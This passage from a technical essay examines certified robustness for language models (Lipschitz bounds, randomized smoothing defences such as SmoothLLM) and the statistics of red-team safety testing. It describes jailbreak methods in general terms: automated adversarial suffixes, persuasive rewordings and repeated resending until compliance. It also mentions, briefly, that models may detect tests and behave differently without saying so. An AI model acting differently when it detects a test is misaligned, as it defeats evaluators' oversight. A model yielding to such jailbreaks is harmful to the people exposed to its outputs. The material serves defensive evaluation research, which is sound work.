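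Two prompts can be close in edit distance or embedding distance and still differ in meaning. "You may now enter" and "You may not enter" differ by one letter. A certificate for all one-letter edits would guarantee that the model treats them alike, when it should treat them differently. Words with opposite meanings, such as "hot" and "cold", appear in similar contexts and can have similar embeddings. A paraphrase, by contrast, can replace nearly every token and keep the meaning. Since prompt sensitivity concerns changes that preserve meaning, neither distance defines the right set of prompts.

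A list of approved substitutions, such as synonyms people have checked, would fit the purpose better. Ataei shows that the exact worst case over such a list can be computed efficiently for one attention head. Certificates obtained by voting over many altered copies of a prompt can also work with substitutions, and they don't require the model's own Lipschitz constant.

The certified radius tends to shrink as answers get longer. To guarantee that a whole greedy answer stays the same, a certificate has to hold at every token, so the smallest margin limits the radius. At the rate of near-ties that Khan and Kumar R found, a 500-token answer would have about 40 positions with a margin of 0.25 or less. If the smallest margin were 0.01, the certified radius would be 300 times smaller than for a token with a margin of 3 and the same Lipschitz constant.

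### Attention redesigned for smaller constants

Researchers can also build models that have lower Lipschitz bounds. Kim and colleagues proposed L2 attention, which multiplies both tokens by the same matrix and uses minus the squared distance between the results as the attention score, in place of the dot product. A token's distance to itself is zero, so its highest attention weight is on itself, and the weights of distant tokens shrink faster than their values grow. For the tokens 0, 10 and −10, the rate of change falls from 67 to about 1.

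L2 attention has a finite Lipschitz constant for inputs of any magnitude, but the bound grows slightly faster than the square root of the prompt's length. The model also loses some flexibility, because L2 attention must use the same matrix for the token doing the attending and the tokens it attends to in order to keep the constant finite. Standard attention uses separate matrices.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, redesigned more of the network. They removed normalization, scaled down the attention scores, limited how much each weight matrix could stretch its input, and made each layer output a weighted average of its input and its update instead of their sum. They then trained language models with 145 million parameters on internet text. For comparison, they also trained LipsFormer, an earlier design with a Lipschitz-continuous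 replacement for every component:

| Model | Proven bound | Next tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Tightest limit on the weights | 10 | 21.2% |
| Looser limit | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Loosest limit, with four times the training text | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| LipsFormer | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% |
| Ordinary model | None | 39.4% |

The model with a Lipschitz bound of 10 predicted little more than half as many tokens correctly as the ordinary model. The model that matched the ordinary model's accuracy had a bound of 10²⁶⁴. For any realistic margin, its certified radius would be far too small to represent in FP32, whose smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵.

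Newhouse and colleagues think their bounds may be loose. On a large batch of text, the largest internal value was 160 in the model with the bound of 10²⁶⁴ and 148,480 in the ordinary model, so the first model seems to operate far from its worst case. A much smaller model, with 2 million parameters and trained on Shakespeare, reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2.

In theory, a model with a low Lipschitz constant can still be useful. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) constructs a transformer whose output never changes by more than the token being updated does, as long as the other tokens stay fixed. It proves that such transformers can approximate any function with the same property, to any accuracy, on a bounded set of inputs. But rewording a prompt mostly changes the other tokens, and for those the paper proves only that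 some finite constant exists. The theorem also doesn't show that training would find a good model, or that functions this smooth can model language well.

The most direct evidence on certificates comes from image models. Gupta and Verma switched 14 trained image transformers to L2 attention, which reduced accuracy by 0.1 to 1.7 percentage points. Lowering the bounds then reduced it by another 3.7 to 5.9 points. Even so, they could certify images only for the two smallest models, which they attribute to a very loose bound that rises with depth and size.

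They also applied their method to small transformers and to convolutional networks, an older design for images that combines neighbouring pixels. The last two columns give the share of images that each model classified correctly with a certificate at the same radius:

| Image collection | Transformer's bound before | Transformer's bound after | Transformer | Best convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
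| MNIST | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 1.2 | 54.5% | 61.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9.1 | 33.1% | 69.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 6.3 × 10¹⁴ | 12.1 | 9.1% | 25.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | 13.2 | 2.3% | 26.3% |

Brau and colleagues report in their October 2026 review that, to their knowledge, nobody has yet certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. They consider Lipschitz limits in transformers more useful for keeping training stable than for certification.

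Errors in the software that computes a bound can make the resulting certificate wrong. Brau and colleagues describe a test of one published certification program for image classifiers. The program declared a model robust on 98.42% of test images, yet the testers found perturbations within the certified radius that fooled the model on an even larger share. The usual method for finding a matrix's largest stretch is a common source of error because it approaches the answer from below. If the software stops early, it underestimates L, and because the radius is the margin divided by √2 · L, the certified radius is then too large.

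## Certificates of robustness from randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing produces a robustness certificate without bounding the model's own Lipschitz constant. It runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the input and takes a vote among the outputs. A small change to the input hardly changes the distribution of altered copies, so it can shift the vote only a little, no matter how much the model's output varies from copy to copy.

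### From noise to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard result, for images. Their method works with any classifier:

1. Add random noise to every number in the input, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify the noisy copy, and repeat this thousands of times.
3. Return the most common class.
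4. Work out from the counts a lower bound p on the chance that a noisy copy gets that class, allowing for luck in the draws.

With two classes and p above one half, the vote can't change as long as the perturbation is shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a fraction p of a normal distribution lies. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and 1.28 for p = 0.9. So with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

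This follows from the worst case, which is the classifier that a given perturbation hurts most among all those that give the winning class to 90% of the noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues show that the 10% of copies this classifier puts in other classes all lie beyond a flat boundary in the direction of the perturbation. The boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the input, a distance of 0.64. Moving the input 0.3 towards the boundary moves the noisy copies with it, and the winning share falls from 90% to 75%. At 0.64 the share reaches 50%, and the vote is tied. For every other classifier with the same p, the winning share is at least as high after the same move.

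More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also hides what is in the picture. These are results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs:

| Radius | σ | Accuracy of the vote | Correct and certified at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

A perturbation of length 1 is small for a photograph. It could change one pixel by the full range of 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

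### A steady vote from an erratic model

The theorem assumes nothing about the classifier, which may even answer at random. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request on 90% of noisy copies and complies on the other 10%, and the points where it complies are so finely scattered that every input has one within a distance of one billionth. The model alone has no robustness, because a tiny perturbation can always flip its answer, but the majority vote over noisy copies still has a certified radius of 0.64. A certificate of this kind could therefore hold even for a chaotic model.

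But the certificate covers only the voting system. If a developer certifies that system and then deploys the plain model to save money, users get no guarantee.

Voting also needs a small set of possible outcomes, but two answers from a chatbot rarely match word for word. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge to label each answer harmful or harmless, and certifies the majority label. So far the certificates cover only changes to an image, with the prompt text fixed.

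Their theorem allows for a judge that makes mistakes. If the judge is wrong with probability ε and labels a share q of answers harmless, the true share is (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). With q = 0.85 and ε = 0.05, the true share is about 0.89. They conclude that any judge with an error rate below one half is good enough, because its errors can only make the majority look smaller than it is.

This holds only if the judge errs equally often in both directions. Suppose a judge labels 20% of harmful answers harmless but labels every harmless answer correctly. If only 45% of the answers are harmless, the judge will label 56% of them harmless, and the system could certify a harmless majority that doesn't exist.

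### Hiding words instead of adding noise

Words are discrete, so smoothing methods for text delete, mask or replace some words at random instead of adding a small amount of noise. The proof of robustness relies on the randomized copies that no longer contain any of the attacker's changes.

Suppose each copy keeps 10 randomly chosen words of a 100-word prompt, and an attacker has replaced three of the prompt's words. The chance that a copy contains none of the three is (90/100) × (89/99) × (88/98), or 73%. Those copies are the same as they would have been without the attack. At worst, the attack changes the votes of the other 27%. If refusal had 80% of the vote before, it keeps at least 53%, which is still a majority, so the system can certify that replacing any three words will not change the refusal.

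Even a unanimous vote can certify at most six replaced words, because six are all missing from 52% of copies but seven are all missing from only 47%. If the software keeps half the words or more, it can't certify even one. A single replaced word would then appear in at least half of the copies, and a model that complied whenever that word appeared could produce a tie or a majority for compliance. Without further assumptions about the model, a certificate therefore requires hiding most of the prompt.

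*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes words and certifies robustness up to a certain number of word edits. Deletion alone also covers insertions and replacements, because two texts that differ by a few edits become identical once the differing words are removed. Longer texts stay recognisable after losing a larger share of their words, so AdaptDel deletes words from them at a higher rate. A second version, AdaptDel+, tunes the rate separately for each range of lengths.

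They trained RoBERTa, an older language model, to classify the shortened texts:

| Task | Average length in words | Accuracy without smoothing | AdaptDel: accuracy | AdaptDel: average certified edits | AdaptDel+: accuracy | AdaptDel+: average certified edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, five ratings | 134 | 69.3% | 57.0% | 1.0 | 56.2% | 0.8 |
| Film reviews, good or bad | 231 | 93.5% | 88.0% | 2.9 | 88.1% | 2.8 |
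| Spam detection | 228 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 6.3 | 96.9% | 12.4 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 97.9% | 5.7 | 95.1% | 10.7 |

Spam emails and film reviews have similar lengths, but the spam detector loses much less accuracy than the review classifier and is certified against more edits. Spam probably contains many signs that it is spam, while a review's verdict may depend on a few words. Requests to a chatbot may be more like reviews, since one word can decide whether a request is dangerous.

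Huang and colleagues also count the texts that each certificate covers. For AdaptDel+ on spam, the median is more than 10⁷², but nearly all of those texts are gibberish, and the certificate usually wouldn't cover a paraphrase that replaces 20 words.

### A certificate that rests on an estimate

In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) apply smoothing to ChatGPT-3.5. They first have a language model shorten the text to its most important words. Then they make copies by masking some of these words at random and filling the gaps with similar words, and discard copies whose meaning differs too much from that of the largest group of similar copies. With 1,000 copies per text, the average certified radius was 3.51 replaced words for news topics, 1.58 for sentences from film reviews and 1.16 for school arithmetic problems.

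In a separate test with Vicuna, an open chatbot model, the smoothed system classified 84.3% of news stories and 91.0% of film reviews correctly. Wang and colleagues compare these results with other smoothing methods but not with Vicuna without smoothing, so it isn't clear how much smoothing reduces accuracy.

CluCERT's radii are better read as estimates than as proven limits. The formula multiplies the attacker's share of the copies (27% in the earlier example) by a factor γ, the highest chance that the verdict changes when a replaced word is visible. The safe choice is γ = 1. Wang and colleagues set γ to the winning share of the vote, assuming that the verdict is roughly independent of whether a replaced word is visible. But attackers choose words because they change the verdict. In the 100-word example, a vote of 80% certifies three words with γ = 1 and four with γ = 0.8, so certifying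 the fourth word depends on the assumption.

The proof also requires that a masked word have no effect on the copy. But CluCERT takes its synonyms from WordNet, a database of related words, and looking up a synonym requires the original word, so an attacker's word can influence a copy even when it has been masked. The radius also covers changes to the shortened text, not to the text the user typed, where a single change might alter which words are kept in the shortened version.

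### SmoothLLM and its assumption

Some attackers use automated search to find a string of odd-looking characters that makes a model comply when added to a request it would normally refuse. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that randomly changing 10% of the characters in such a string could cut its success rate to below 1%.

Their defence makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and has the model answer all of them. A judge labels the answers, and the user gets one that agrees with the majority label. The defence lowers accuracy on ordinary tasks by an amount they describe as modest but not negligible.

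Robey and colleagues calculate how often the defence works by assuming that each string is k-unstable, meaning that the attack fails if at least k of the string's characters change and succeeds otherwise. They call this a simplifying assumption. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues needs no assumption about how the model reacts to changes.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, checked it on Llama 2 and Vicuna, each with 7 billion parameters. The success rate fell quickly as more characters changed, but it didn't reach zero. For Llama 2, with characters changed one at a time, they fitted this curve:

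success rate ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

They therefore propose a weaker assumption. A string is (k, ε)-unstable if the attack succeeds on at most a fraction ε of the copies in which at least k of the string's characters have changed.

In the worked example, an organisation accepts ε = 0.05. The curve drops below 5% at about 5.5 characters, so k is 6. The last 100 of the prompt's 240 characters are the attack string, and the defence changes 24 characters in each copy. On average, 10 of the changed characters fall in the string, and at least 6 do in 97.8% of copies. The attack fails on at least 95% of those copies, so each copy is safe with probability at least 0.978 × 0.95, or 0.929.

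With ten votes, the attack succeeds only if it works on at least six copies. The chance of that is about 1 in 50,000, so the calculated protection is 99.998%, far above the organisation's target of 95%. Two votes would already give 99.5%, because a tie counts as safe.

The fitted curve never falls below 0.013, so no value of k can justify an ε under 1.3%. Even an ε of 0.02 requires k = 10, and only 58% of copies have that many changes in the string. If we count only those copies, the guarantee from ten votes drops to 78%. When the defence changes a block of neighbouring characters instead, the fitted floor is 0.043. An ε of 0.05 then requires k = 28, but the defence changes only 24 characters.

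A more serious problem is that the definition of ε applies to each string separately, while Kumarappan and Mehrotra fit the curve to averages over many prompts. An average success rate of 5% could mean that every string succeeds on 5% of its altered copies, in which case voting stops almost all of them. It could also mean that 5% of strings succeed on every copy and the rest never succeed. Voting would then stop none of that 5%, and the attacker's chance would be 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 50,000. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to test many altered copies of each string and report the results for each string separately.

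Attackers can also adapt. Robey and colleagues found in tests that SmoothLLM resisted a version of the search that took the defence into account, but their proof doesn't guarantee this. An attacker who looked for strings that survive character changes might find some to which the fitted curve doesn't apply. Attacks that reword the request persuasively already resist character changes to some extent. In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's tests, their success rate generally fell more slowly as more characters changed and levelled off at a higher value, presumably because a few typos don't alter what a request means.

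### Two schemes from 2026

In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) certify a safety filter that examines a picture and a text together. They chose cases where the picture and the text each look harmless alone but not together. Their certificate covers changes to both at once. Like the theorem of Cohen and colleagues, the proof makes no assumption about how the filter works or how the attacker searches.

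The certified changes to the text are small. On average, the filter's "unsafe" verdict was guaranteed to hold with up to about three tokens added at the end. If the attacker could replace tokens anywhere, the average was 1.02 tokens for a certificate covering text alone and 0.33 for the joint certificate. These averages are for the 100 of 400 examples for which at least one method could certify anything. With five added tokens, the certificate covered almost none of the examples. The 100-character attack string in Kumarappan and Mehrotra's example would be much longer than five tokens.

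Even these results depend on a very cautious filter, which flags an input if more than about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies looks unsafe. A threshold that low makes "unsafe" verdicts easier to certify, but it could also flag many harmless inputs.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) report much larger radii in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. They hide a random share of the user's tokens, vote over the results, and train Llama-3-8B to handle the missing tokens. In their tests, this cut the success rate of one automated attack from 84.2% to 1.2%. With 70% of tokens kept, they report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens against that attack.

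That radius doesn't follow from their proof. Let ρ be the chance that a copy contains none of the changed tokens. The proof shows that the winning verdict's lead over the other must exceed 2 − 2ρ, but the theorem and the algorithm use 1 − 2ρ. A lead can't be larger than 1, so by the proof ρ has to be above one half. With 70% of tokens kept, ρ is only 0.3 for a single changed token, so the method can't certify even one. (The mistaken formula doesn't explain the figure of 14.6 either. With the 100,000 copies they used, it allows at most 7.)

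The correct condition changes the trade-off between safety and usefulness. The accuracy figures here are for MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam:

| Tokens kept | Exam accuracy | Median radius reported | Largest radius the proof allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.2% | 28 | 6 |
| 20% | 48.6% | 24 | 3 |
| 30% | 56.1% | 21 | 1 |
| 50% | 65.8% | 15 | 0 |
| 70% | 67.9% | 8 | 0 |
| 90% | 68.3% | 1 | 0 |

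Cheng and colleagues recommend keeping 70% of the prompt, at which the model is nearly as accurate as it is with 90%. At that setting the defence may well stop the attacks they tried, but it has no certificate. To certify robustness to six changed tokens, they would have to hide so much of the prompt that the model would do little better on the exam than guessing.

### The price in model calls

AdaptDel runs its classifier 5,000 times per text, which takes two to four seconds because the classifier is small. Delattre and colleagues run their filter 10,000 times per input, which takes 44 to 500 seconds on a powerful GPU, depending on how thorough the certificate is. Each run of a chatbot has to generate an answer, so if one answer takes five seconds of computing, 1,000 runs take 83 minutes.

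Fewer runs would often be enough. If 1,000 noisy copies of an image all get the same class, the certified radius is 2.46σ at 99.9% confidence. With 100,000 unanimous copies it is 3.81σ, about 55% larger for a hundred times the computation. Seferis and colleagues also find that using 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples than usual reduces the radius only a little.

For the 100-word prompt with 10 words kept, 1,000 unanimous votes are enough to certify the maximum of six replaced words. Ten unanimous votes certify two replaced words at 95% confidence. SmoothLLM's guarantee from ten votes can be much stronger only because it relies on an assumption about how attacks behave.

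More computation would not extend these certificates to paraphrases, since a paraphrase can replace nearly every word. To cover them, the random step would have to turn a prompt and its paraphrase into the same copies more than half the time. Deleting or masking words can't do that when the two texts have few words in common. A program that rewrote every prompt into a standard form might, but someone would have to prove that it gives all paraphrases of a request the same form, and the program would probably be a language model that is itself sensitive to wording.

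## What a sample of tests can and cannot support

Without a certificate, testers have to use the prompts they tried to estimate how often a model fails. The tested prompts must be a random sample of the prompts that matter, but the model doesn't have to treat similar prompts alike. Testers could therefore estimate the average failure rate in the usual way even if language models were chaotic, but they could not assume that a model that refuses one wording of a request will refuse another.

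### When a test finds no failures

Suppose a model fails on a share p of some population of prompts, and testers draw n prompts from it at random. Each one passes with probability 1 − p, so the chance that they all pass is

P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ

To get an upper bound on p, testers look for the rate at which a clean result would become surprising. By convention, that means a chance of 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

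p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. If the true rate were above 1%, 300 tests would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 1% isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how likely a high rate was before the test.

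Kaur (2026) applies this to safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would pass such a test 59% of the time. Reducing its chance of passing to 5% would take about 3,000 prompts, and the largest of the eight test collections that Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

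If the test finds failures, a similar calculation gives a range for the failure rate. The invented test at the start, with 10 unsafe answers to 2,000 requests, is compatible with rates from about 0.24% to 0.92%.

These bounds apply to the failures that the judge detects. If a judge misses a fifth of harmful answers, a bound of 0.57% on the rate of flagged answers becomes a bound of about 0.72% on the rate of all harmful answers.

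### When a clean result is strong evidence

An upper bound doesn't say how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. To work that out, Kaur compares two possibilities: the model fails at some rate p, or it fails at half that rate. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean test under the first possibility divided by the chance under the second:

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

Multiplying the earlier odds of the higher rate by Λ gives the new odds. This is what happens with 520 prompts if both rates seemed equally likely beforehand:

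| Higher rate | Lower rate | Chance of the higher rate after no failures | Chance of the higher rate after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 21% | 35% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 49% | 66% |

Finding no failures in a test is strong evidence against a given failure rate when that rate should have produced several. If a model failed on 1% of prompts, a test of 520 prompts should produce about five failures, so finding none suggests the rate is lower. If it failed on 0.01%, the same test would probably find none, so a clean result is almost no evidence against that rate.

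Kaur also argues that a clean result can outweigh a single failure, and gives the 1% case as an example. The example is a little misleading because, as the table shows, a single failure in that case is also evidence for the lower rate, since we would expect more than one failure at either rate. With 520 prompts, a clean result outweighs a single failure that is evidence for the higher rate only if the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

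The more harmful a mistake would be, the stronger the evidence has to be. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times worse than delaying a safe one, and starts with even odds that the model is safe. To justify release, a clean result then has to shift the odds by a factor of 100. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 prompts if the higher rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

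Testers also need only one reproducible harmful answer to show that the model can produce such an answer, but no number of harmless answers can rule out that possibility.

### Why these bounds don't need smooth behaviour

Let h(x) be the chance that the model fails on prompt x, and Q(x) the share of the population that consists of that prompt. The average failure rate is

p = Σ Q(x) · h(x)

A prompt drawn at random from Q leads to a failure with probability p, whatever pattern the failures form. The rule of three relies only on this and the independence of the draws. It does not require the model to behave similarly on similar prompts, so chaos would not invalidate it.

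Two models could each fail on 1% of prompts in different ways. Model A fails on every request about one chemical and on nothing else. Model B's failures have no pattern, so each wording of any request has a 1% chance of being one that fails, regardless of how the model handles similar wordings. A test of 520 randomly chosen prompts would find no failures about 0.5% of the time for either model.

A single test result is stronger evidence about nearby prompts for model A than for model B. If model A refuses a request, it will almost certainly refuse a rewording too. Model B still has a 1% chance of failing on each new wording after it refuses, so somebody who tries 100 wordings has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works. When behaviour is irregular, then, testers can't infer from one prompt's result how the model will respond to untested prompts near it. Real models seem to fall somewhere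 between A and B, since Zhou and colleagues found that 5% to 13% of the requests that got a safe answer in their original wording got an unsafe one in some rewording.

Smooth behaviour would also help when real prompts differ slightly from test prompts. If h has a Lipschitz constant L, and shifting the test prompts by an average distance d would turn the test population into the real one, then the failure rates on the two populations differ by at most L·d. For a model like B, L is too large for this bound to be useful.

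Another way to relate the two populations works for any model. If no prompt is more than three times as common in real use as in the test population, the failure rate in real use is at most three times the rate in the test population. But testers would need good data on real use to know whether that condition holds.

### Prompts that aren't a random sample

The bounds are much more vulnerable to non-random sampling. Researchers wrote or selected the prompts in most safety benchmarks, rather than drawing them at random from the prompts a model will receive. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries.

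Some of that gap is unsurprising, because most users don't ask for help with crimes. Kaur points out that the comparison doesn't show how far the benchmarks are from real attacks, and knows of no large public collection of such attacks. But finding no failures in a sample from one population of prompts sets no limit on the failure rate in another unless something links the two, because the model could fail on the prompts that the test never draws.

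A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, warns that test prompts can contain cues that change a model's behaviour and are unlikely to appear in real use. It adds that a model can detect a test without mentioning it. Testing more prompts with the same cues wouldn't solve this problem.

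### Similar prompts and shared templates

Test prompts often come in families, such as several versions of one request. Results within a family tend to agree, so each extra version adds less information than a new request would. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

Here m is the number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts are about as informative as 153 independent ones. Kaur cautions that this is an approximation, and that testers should calculate the actual bound with a model of the dependence instead of putting 153 into the formula for independent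 tests.

Smooth behaviour makes this problem worse. Suppose 520 prompts consist of 52 families of ten versions each. If the versions fail independently of one another, all 520 count as separate tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate if none fail is 0.57%. If the model treats all ten versions in a family alike, only 52 count, and the bound rises to 5.6%. Zhou and colleagues' five forms of each request again fell between these extremes. Depending on the model, 12% to 28% of requests got at least one unsafe answer, compared with the 26% to 58% expected if the forms had failed independently.

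If every item in a test uses the same template, the test samples only one template, however many items it has. GPT-4o-mini gave unsafe answers to 7.6% of the 370 requests in the original English and 13.5% in Chinese. Testing thousands more requests in English would have made the English figure more precise, but it would not have shown that the rate was higher in Chinese. The same limit applies when every question has the same layout or surrounding instructions.

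This doesn't matter if the product always uses that same template, because then the claim is only about that template. Otherwise, testers can pick a template at random for each item, which takes almost no extra work. Each answer is then a random draw from the combined population of requests and templates, so the simple bound applies again.

### Model updates and opponents

A test result applies only to the version of the model that testers ran. After an update, the old sample no longer supports an upper bound on the failure rate unless somebody can show that the new version's verdicts rarely differ from the old one's. Running the test again solves this only if developers haven't used the test prompts to train or adjust the model. NAAIMES advises evaluators to tune prompts and settings on different items from those they report results on. It also recommends recording the model's version, provider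 and settings, since providers can alter a model's behaviour by changing how they serve it.

Attackers are a harder problem because they don't pick prompts at random. If one prompt in a million gets past a model's refusals, a random test of 520 prompts will almost certainly miss it, and so will most users, but an attacker with a good search method may still find it. A random sample can put an upper bound on the share of prompts that fail, but not on how badly the model does on the worst prompt. Ruling out failure on every prompt in a set requires a worst-case guarantee, such as a certificate from randomized smoothing.

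Some attackers can resend the same wording instead of searching for a new one. Larsen examined the 454 combinations of model and request in which at least one of 20 answers fully complied. For the median combination, an attacker would need an expected two attempts to get a compliant answer. This figure excludes requests where compliance was too rare to appear in 20 answers, so it applies to the requests that models refuse least reliably rather than to harmful requests in general.

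Testers can still learn something about attackers if they sample attacks instead of prompts. Kaur treats a whole campaign by one attacker as a single trial, so an expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. If none of 20 independent campaigns succeeds, the rule for zero failures gives an upper bound of 14% on the success rate of such campaigns. The bound doesn't require smooth behaviour either, but it covers only attackers like the ones in the sample, not somebody who later invents a better method.

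A few good campaigns can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds of a 0.1% failure rate, as opposed to 0.05%, by the same factor.

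If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of safe models, one failure lowers the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of only 1.5. Testers therefore need to know how often their method succeeds against both dangerous and safe models. They can measure the rate for dangerous models by trying the method on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur says that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result.

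### Prompts and repeats as two levels

Testers who send each prompt several times are sampling at two levels, first the prompts and then the answers to each. The design effect covers this too. With N prompts, R answers to each and a correlation ρ between answers to the same prompt, the effective sample size is

N · R / (1 + (R − 1) · ρ)

For 50 prompts, 10 repeats and a correlation of 0.5, this is 500/5.5, or about 91. More repeats hardly help:

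| Answers per prompt | Total answers | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 67 |
| 5 | 250 | 83 |
| 10 | 500 | 91 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 99 |

The effective sample size cannot exceed N/ρ, which is 100 here. Asking 500 different prompts once each would give 500 independent answers for the same number of model calls.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured this correlation by running 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times per problem under each of two prompts, at a temperature of 0.3. The correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 between models, with a median of 0.74. On average, about 80% of problems had the same result in all five runs, so repeats had little variation to average out. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the median model's error bars by only 14%.

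Repeats would probably be more useful at higher temperatures, because answers to the same problem would vary more. Zhou and colleagues reran harmful requests at temperature zero and found no new failures, so the reruns added almost nothing to the estimate of the average rate.

The right error bars depend on whether the claim is about the tested prompts or about new ones. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in February 2026, uses "benchmark accuracy" for the tested prompts and "generalized accuracy" for new ones. On a difficult science test, some pairs of models differed clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

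Treating all answers as independent can give the wrong error bars both for new problems and for a fixed set. In the programming study, the error bars were about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed set. With the correct error bars for new problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking were too close to separate.

The zero-failure bound likewise differs between the tested prompts and new ones. Suppose a model answers each of 50 random prompts 10 times, and every answer is safe. Its average failure rate on those 50 prompts is at most about 3/500, or 0.6%. For new prompts, the guaranteed bound is weaker, at 5.8%, the same as if the model had answered each prompt once. The model might fail every time on 5% of prompts, none of them in the sample, and repeating the sampled prompts would not reveal this.

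Readers can't always tell which rate a published result describes. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model. According to the report, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. But testers had sampled five responses per prompt, and the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Readers can calculate a range for the share of prompts that produced a harmful response, 0.33% to 3.09%, but not for the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

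### One wording per item or several

A tester who can always write another request usually learns more from a new request in a random wording than from a second wording of an old request, because the new request samples both requests and wordings. Testing several wordings per request becomes useful when the tester runs out of new requests or wants to know how much wording matters.

Using a fixed number of calls on MMLU, Messing compared asking each question three times with asking as many questions as possible once. A third method used estimates of each source of error to choose between more questions, more wordings and more repeats. When there were enough calls to cover every question, the third method added new wordings and had about half the error of asking each question once in a single wording.

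*How Many Prompts, Models, and Runs?* has similar results for language models as raters, which is closer to the judging stage of a safety test. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), the models rated how appropriate language learners' replies were. Dependability runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the ratings contain no measurement error:

| Wordings of the instructions | Models | Runs | Calls per reply | Dependability |
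|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 0.91 |

Four calls spread over two wordings and two models did better than five repeats of one set-up. Increasing the number of calls from 12 to 60 by adding repeats made almost no improvement.

Testing several wordings of each request matters more when the aim is to find requests that can fail at all. In Zhou and colleagues' safety test, a single form found on average 53% of the requests that got an unsafe answer in any of the five forms, and three forms found 85%. Five forms reach 100% only by definition, and a sixth could have exposed more requests, so these figures don't give a general rule for how many wordings to use.

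Testing more wordings can raise but never lower the share of requests that fail in at least one wording, while the average unsafe rate can move up or down. Testers should therefore report the two figures separately and say how many wordings they tried.

### How many repeats

Recent recommendations range from one answer per prompt to about 100, mostly because the studies have different aims:

| Aim | Answers per prompt | Source |
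|---|---|---|
| Average score over many problems | 2 or 3 in a pilot, then more problems | Zhou and colleagues, on programming |
| Usual verdict on each harmful request | 1 at temperature zero, 3 at low temperature, more at higher ones | Larsen |
| Failure rate of each prompt | 20 to 50 | Broadwater |

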